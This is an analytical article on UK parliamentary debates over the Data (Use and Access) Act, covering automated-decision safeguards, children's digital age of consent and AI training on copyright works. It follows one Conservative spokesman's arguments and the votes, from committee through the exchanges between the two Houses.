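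But the clause relaxes the law for significant decisions generally and keeps the stricter rule mainly for those that use special category data, regardless of how much the decision matters. A computer could refuse someone a mortgage based only on their income and debts, and the stricter rule would not apply. Collins objected at second reading that limiting the stronger protection to certain kinds of data could leave many significant decisions without meaningful human review, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025).

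Other critics focused on the same change. In *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024), the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation described it as a move from a general prohibition to one covering only decisions based on special category data, and feared that children would face more discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, discussed automated decisions first in its *Policy briefing* (2025) to the committee.

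Public Law Project, a legal charity, said in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the Government risked missing an opportunity to improve and clarify the safeguards. Article 22C, for example, requires "information" about a decision but does not itself say that the organisation must explain its reasons. The refused borrower may find it hard to contest the decision if she does not know whether she was refused because of her income or an old missed payment.

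In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Clement-Jones shared Iqbal Mohamed's concern that people would have to enforce their own rights. This seems the most serious objection. Human review on request helps people who know that a computer refused them, think the decision was wrong and have time to complain. The old rule made the organisation consider the question before it refused anyone.

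Collins also worried that Article 22D would give ministers considerable powers to amend or set aside the safeguards through secondary legislation, which Parliament can approve or reject but normally cannot amend. When Bryant told her that the requirement for meaningful human involvement helped considerably, she replied that she wanted to be sure no Secretary of State could undermine it. Her concern is reasonable, because a future minister could make regulations defining a brief check by an employee as meaningful involvement.

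### What Spencer said about automated decisions

Spencer spoke for 97 words on these clauses on 11 March, by Beyond the Vote's count. He called them "a really interesting set of clauses" and singled out the debate on automated decisions in both Houses. He said automated decision-making was already "everywhere in every part of our lives" and mentioned the Spotify app on his phone.

Neither version of the law normally covers software that picks songs, because a recommendation has no legal or similarly significant effect on the listener. The dispute over clause 80 was about decisions such as refusing someone a loan.

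Spencer did not discuss automated decisions in his speeches at report stage or on the Lords messages in May and June. His party had little reason to oppose the clause. Whittingdale had told the House he was "delighted" that the bill kept areas of the Conservatives' own bill largely unchanged, including automated decision-making.

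## Children's data and AI training on copyright works

At report stage on 7 May 2025, Spencer spoke for two Conservative proposals besides new clause 21 on sex data. New clause 19 concerned children on social media, and new clause 20 concerned AI and copyright. He asked ministers for reviews and plans on both subjects, but by June he supported a demand for copyright legislation.

### What the digital age of consent does

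An online service that relies on consent to process personal data needs a parent's agreement if the user is below the digital age of consent. Raising that age from 13 to 16 would require TikTok to obtain a parent's consent or find another lawful ground for using a 14-year-old's data, but it would not by itself stop the child from using the app.

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, told the House that the age of 13 came from a 1998 American law, whose drafters had first proposed 16. European data protection law later set 16 as the default but let countries choose a lower age. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland kept 16, and the UK chose 13.

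Josh MacAlister, a Labour MP and former teacher, had brought a private Member's bill on the subject two months earlier. According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2025), it would have required the Government to decide within a year whether to raise the age to 16. MacAlister said he had narrowed the bill to win Government support. Sir Ashley Fox, a Conservative, complained that ministers could do everything left in it without legislation. Spencer spoke for the Opposition in the debate on the bill and cited an American study that had followed more than 6,500 children, according to Beyond the Vote.

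### New clause 19

Spencer's new clause 19 also began with a review, giving the Secretary of State 12 months from Royal Assent to examine how the age of consent worked for social media and publish a report. The review had to consider whether a higher age was desirable, given the evidence on children's education and their social and emotional development, and whether it was workable for particular platforms that the evidence showed to be unsuitable for under-16s.

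Ministers would then have had six months to give Parliament a plan for raising the age to 16, unless the review found this unnecessary. The clause therefore favoured a higher age, whereas MacAlister's bill had left the question open.

Spencer said it would "de facto" raise the age for inappropriate social media within 18 months, but the text required only a plan by then and set no date for carrying it out.

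The Liberal Democrats wanted to change the law immediately. Their new clause 1 raised the age to 16 for social networks that use personal data to select content or target advertising. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, said she agreed with everything Spencer had said about keeping children safe and asked why he would not support the clause. She argued that the details he was worried about could be settled during implementation.

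Spencer's first reason, according to Parallel Parliament, was that the definition of a social network might cover messaging services such as WhatsApp, or useful education and health services. His second was that nobody yet knew whether age checks would work for children between 13 and 16.

The first reason was weak, because new clause 1 expressly exempted education and health services and applied only where a network used data to personalise what people saw. It would have had little effect on a service that only delivered messages.

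His argument about age checks was stronger. Hinds cited research by 5Rights in which test accounts were opened on Instagram with a date of birth that nobody verified. He also said that checking age was harder at 13 than at 18. A child who can get round the present limit by typing in a false birthday can get round a higher one the same way. But this is a reason to improve the checks whatever the age limit is, and Parliament could have set the higher age and allowed time to prepare for it.

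### Had the Conservatives promised a ban?

Max Wilkinson of the Liberal Democrats said the Conservatives had told the press they were pushing for a ban on social media for under-16s. Spencer had tabled a review of the age of data consent, and Wilkinson said the proposal could not be both.

Spencer answered that a responsible Opposition had to look at the detail. Bryant said he was "getting a bit lost" and asked whether the Conservatives thought the age should rise. Spencer replied that it should rise unless the evidence showed this was unnecessary, and that the effects of the Online Safety Act might show that. Wilkinson asked his question twice more. Spencer explained the new clause again each time, but neither confirmed nor denied the briefing.

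Spencer had already answered the question about policy in his speech, where he called for safeguards for children, but "not through outright bans or blanket restrictions". New clause 19 did not contain a ban, even if someone in his party had briefed journalists about one.

Later in the debate Spencer said the Liberal Democrats' position was "We don't want to think about it, but let's bring in a blanket ban." This was unfair, since new clause 1 restricted the use of children's data but still let children use social media. Victoria Collins replied that her party had thought "long and hard" and had worked with many charities.

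Bryant opposed both clauses. He pointed to new duties under the Online Safety Act, due in July, and to a study led by Dr Amy Orben of Cambridge University on how to investigate the effects of smartphones and social media on children. Hinds said the regulator's new codes dealt with material unsuitable for under-18s and did not enforce the minimum age of 13. Bryant accepted that this was "a fair point".

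MPs rejected new clause 1 by 295 votes to 76, with no Conservative voting on either side. They then rejected new clause 19 by 294 to 160. Its supporters included 91 Conservatives and 55 Liberal Democrats. The Liberal Democrats had criticised the delay but voted for the review after their own proposal failed.

Spencer also connected new clause 19 with "Jools' law", a campaign by Ellen Roome, who could not get access to her son's social media data after his death. He welcomed the bill's new powers for coroners but said they did not fully meet her concerns, and asked how the Government could be sure that companies would keep the data long enough. He argued less convincingly that a higher age of consent would make parents' requests for access to young teenagers' accounts "obsolete". Children could still have accounts with a parent's permission, and agreeing to an account does not entitle a parent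 to read its contents.

The Conservatives later adopted the policy Wilkinson had asked about. In January 2026 Badenoch promised that a Conservative government would ban under-16s from social media. The Labour Government opened a consultation in March 2026 on options that included a ban and a higher digital age of consent.

### Copyright: the Conservative proposals

The committee removed the Lords' copyright provisions in March 2025. Bryant said ministers supported many of the peers' recent amendments in principle but that the amendments did not belong in this bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK government ditches AI copyright protection proposals from data bill*). The Government was still working through more than 11,000 responses to its consultation.

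The Conservatives made their own proposals in committee and developed them at report stage. Spencer later said they had focused on "the outcome—not the process". In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he lists four aims: a clear statement of the law, proportionate transparency, fewer barriers for start-ups, and digital watermarking.

New clause 20, the report-stage version, turned these into four duties for the Secretary of State:

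- By 16 September 2025, issue a statement on how copyright law applies to AI models and to web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites.
- By the same date, give Parliament a plan for making the use of copyright works in AI more transparent.
- Also by that date, give Parliament a plan to help start-ups and smaller AI companies obtain data.
- By 1 July 2026, publish a technical standard for a digital watermark that identifies licensed content and the terms of its licence.

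None of these duties applied to AI companies. The Liberal Democrats' new clauses 2 to 6, which revived the Lords' provisions, went much further. New clause 4, for example, would have required ministers to make regulations forcing developers to disclose the web addresses they had collected material from, with enough information to identify individual works, and to update this every month.

Creators wanted AI companies to disclose which works they had used for training because copyright is hard to enforce without that information. A novelist may suspect that a company trained a model on her books, but unless the company says what it used, she has little evidence to show a court and little reason to expect payment. AI companies replied that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP, answered that creators were asking for the ingredients, not the recipe.

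Bryant thought the Liberal Democrat clauses unworkable. They made the Information Commissioner responsible for enforcement, and he said the Commissioner's office had neither the skills nor the resources. He also doubted that a list of millions of web addresses would help anyone. The Government proposed two new clauses. New clause 16 required an assessment of the economic impact of the four options in the consultation. New clause 17 required a report on technical measures, developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. The assessment and the report were both due within 12 months of the Act.

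Spencer said he was glad that ministers had taken up several of the Conservatives' requests from committee, but added that they had in effect announced "a plan to respond to their own consultation—how innovative!" Two of the four duties he proposed were also duties to produce plans. His proposal's main advantage was its September deadline, which would have come about nine months before the Government's.

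### Had the consultation made the law uncertain?

Spencer considered the statement on copyright law the most important part of new clause 20. He argued that the Government's "ham-fisted consultation" had created doubt about whether copyright protected works from AI training. When he asked, Bryant confirmed that it did. Spencer thanked him and said that creators needed that confirmation formally and in writing. Bryant protested that he had said the same thing several times before.

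Spencer returned to this at the end of the debate, quoting the consultation paper's statement that the application of copyright law to AI training "is disputed". He said ministers had created a lot of uncertainty and owed creators at least as much clarity.

The quotation was damaging to the Government because Bryant had just told the House that the law was "robust and clear". But the dispute predated the consultation. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, said in the same debate that AI developers often claimed the law was unclear when they just did not like it. Bryant saw a contradiction on the other side too, because some people insisted that the law was certain while asking Parliament to change it.

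A formal statement would have been useful to a photographer negotiating with an AI company, but only Parliament and the courts could settle the law. The statement might not have helped with training abroad either, because Bryant's assurance covered "activities in the UK". New clause 2 would have required ministers to make developers with UK links comply with UK copyright law wherever the training took place. Bryant dismissed the clause as telling people to obey the law, but his objection doesn't account for the clause's reach overseas, which would have been a real change.

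Spencer did not press new clause 20 to a vote. MPs rejected new clause 2 by 287 votes to 88. Six Conservatives voted for it and none against, so most of the party took no side in the day's main copyright vote. Dinenage had spoken for new clauses 2 to 5 as well as for Spencer's.

### Backing the Lords on transparency

A week later, the Conservative front bench took a position on Baroness Kidron's Lords amendment 49B, which peers had passed. The amendment required ministers to make regulations on the transparency of copyright works used in AI, with a draft due within 12 months. It left more of the detail to those regulations than new clause 4 had.

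On 14 May, Spencer told MPs that his party had sympathised with earlier versions but had found them too prescriptive and doubted they would work. He said the Conservatives had worked with Kidron on a text they could support. He called it "not a perfect solution" but more reasonable than doing nothing.

This was a real change of position, although Spencer had asked for proportionate transparency all along. New clause 20 would have required a plan, whereas amendment 49B would have required legislation. The new position also let him support creators without choosing between opt-in and opt-out, which he had refused to do in February. Under either system, developers need to disclose what they have used so that rights holders can tell whether their wishes have been respected.

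Bryant mainly objected, according to Westminster Brief, that the amendment would do nothing for creators that day or for many months. He wanted to deal with transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement together. Spencer found it "astounding" that a minister should criticise a proposal for having a run-in period while offering nothing quicker himself. That was a fair answer on timing, but it did not address enforcement, a problem Bryant said nobody had yet solved.

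MPs rejected the amendment. The formal reason was that it would involve a charge on public funds, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

### Three more rounds

After each rejection, Kidron and her supporters either proposed a new text or insisted on the existing one. Amendment 49D, which the Commons debated on 22 May, again required transparency regulations, covering businesses with UK links that make an AI model available. Spencer said that ministers could vary the rules by company size and would have time to finish reviewing the consultation responses before they had to produce a draft.

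Peter Kyle, leading for the Government that day, told MPs he had believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together but now accepted that it could not. Bryant later repeated Kyle's words to the House, as Westminster Brief records. Spencer praised Kyle for admitting mistakes but still called the legislation "the Bill of missed opportunities", naming three: public data, children's use of social media and copyright. He said the Government had "run out of excuses", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). MPs rejected 49D as well.

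Amendment 49F no longer required regulations. Instead, within three months of publishing the report on copyright, the Secretary of State would have had to tell the Commons, among other things, how much infringement was taking place in AI training, and the Government would have had to bring forward a draft bill, according to UK Parliament.

On 3 June, Spencer said that the debate felt "a bit like groundhog day". In the film, a weatherman relives the same day until he learns from his mistakes, and Spencer suggested that ministers treat the Lords amendments as a chance to do the same. He argued that copyright law was "a toothless instrument" if nobody could find out what AI companies had used. He admitted that the Opposition did not have enough votes to win but said that the Government had lost the argument.

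MPs rejected 49F, the Lords held to it, and it came back to the Commons on 10 June. Westminster Brief reports that Bryant, in a prepared reply, cited the tradition that a groundhog that sees its shadow goes back to its den for six more weeks of winter, and said he hoped the exchanges between the Houses would not last that long.

Spencer responded with a parody of Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Gruffalo*. An AI meets a book in a wood and offers it a home. The book tells the AI to ask its author first, the AI decides to "simply just scrape it", and the author objects. The parody ends by recommending content that is "not stolen, but licensed or bought". Spencer said Jacqui Gracey, a member of his team, had written it, and that AI had been "useless" at the task. James Frith, a Labour MP, said he hoped Spencer had asked Donaldson's permission.

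The poem came closer to supporting an opt-in than anything Spencer had said from the front bench in February, since the book insists that the AI ask before it takes. In prose he was more careful, saying that 49F would not restrict the Government's choice of policy or dictate how transparency should work. He also said that creators had lost confidence in anything short of a commitment to legislate, and that ministers had offered reviews one week and a parliamentary working group the next, and might soon offer a citizens' assembly.

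### What had the last Government done?

Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, interrupted to ask why Conservative ministers had done nothing about a problem that went back years. Spencer replied that the Conservatives had not published a consultation calling the law uncertain, and had not "spooked" the creative industries by preferring an opt-out. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party objected that the last Government had not understood what was happening, and said Spencer should apologise for its inaction.

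Spencer repeated that the area was hard to legislate for and that Labour had added to the uncertainty. Neither reply named anything the Conservatives had done. Dinenage gave an example, saying that the last Government had brought AI companies and the creative industries together in a working group until the AI companies walked away. She warned that Labour was about to set up "exactly the same working group" and expect a different result.

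Her intervention disproves the charge that the Conservatives did nothing, but it also shows that their attempt had failed. It was a better argument for legislation than any Spencer made in that exchange, because companies that can walk out of voluntary talks have little reason to agree to disclosure.

### What the Act requires

The Commons rejected 49F again on 10 June but offered changes to the Government's own clauses. The Lords accepted these changes the next day. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that one of them cut a 12-month deadline to nine months. According to Westminster Brief, ministers also promised a working group of parliamentarians, which Baroness Jones said would not replace the work of the select committees.

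The Act requires the Government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both within nine months, with a progress statement after six. It does not require AI developers to disclose what they trained their models on.

Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026, when the nine months ended. They no longer had a preferred option for changing copyright law and wanted more evidence before legislating.
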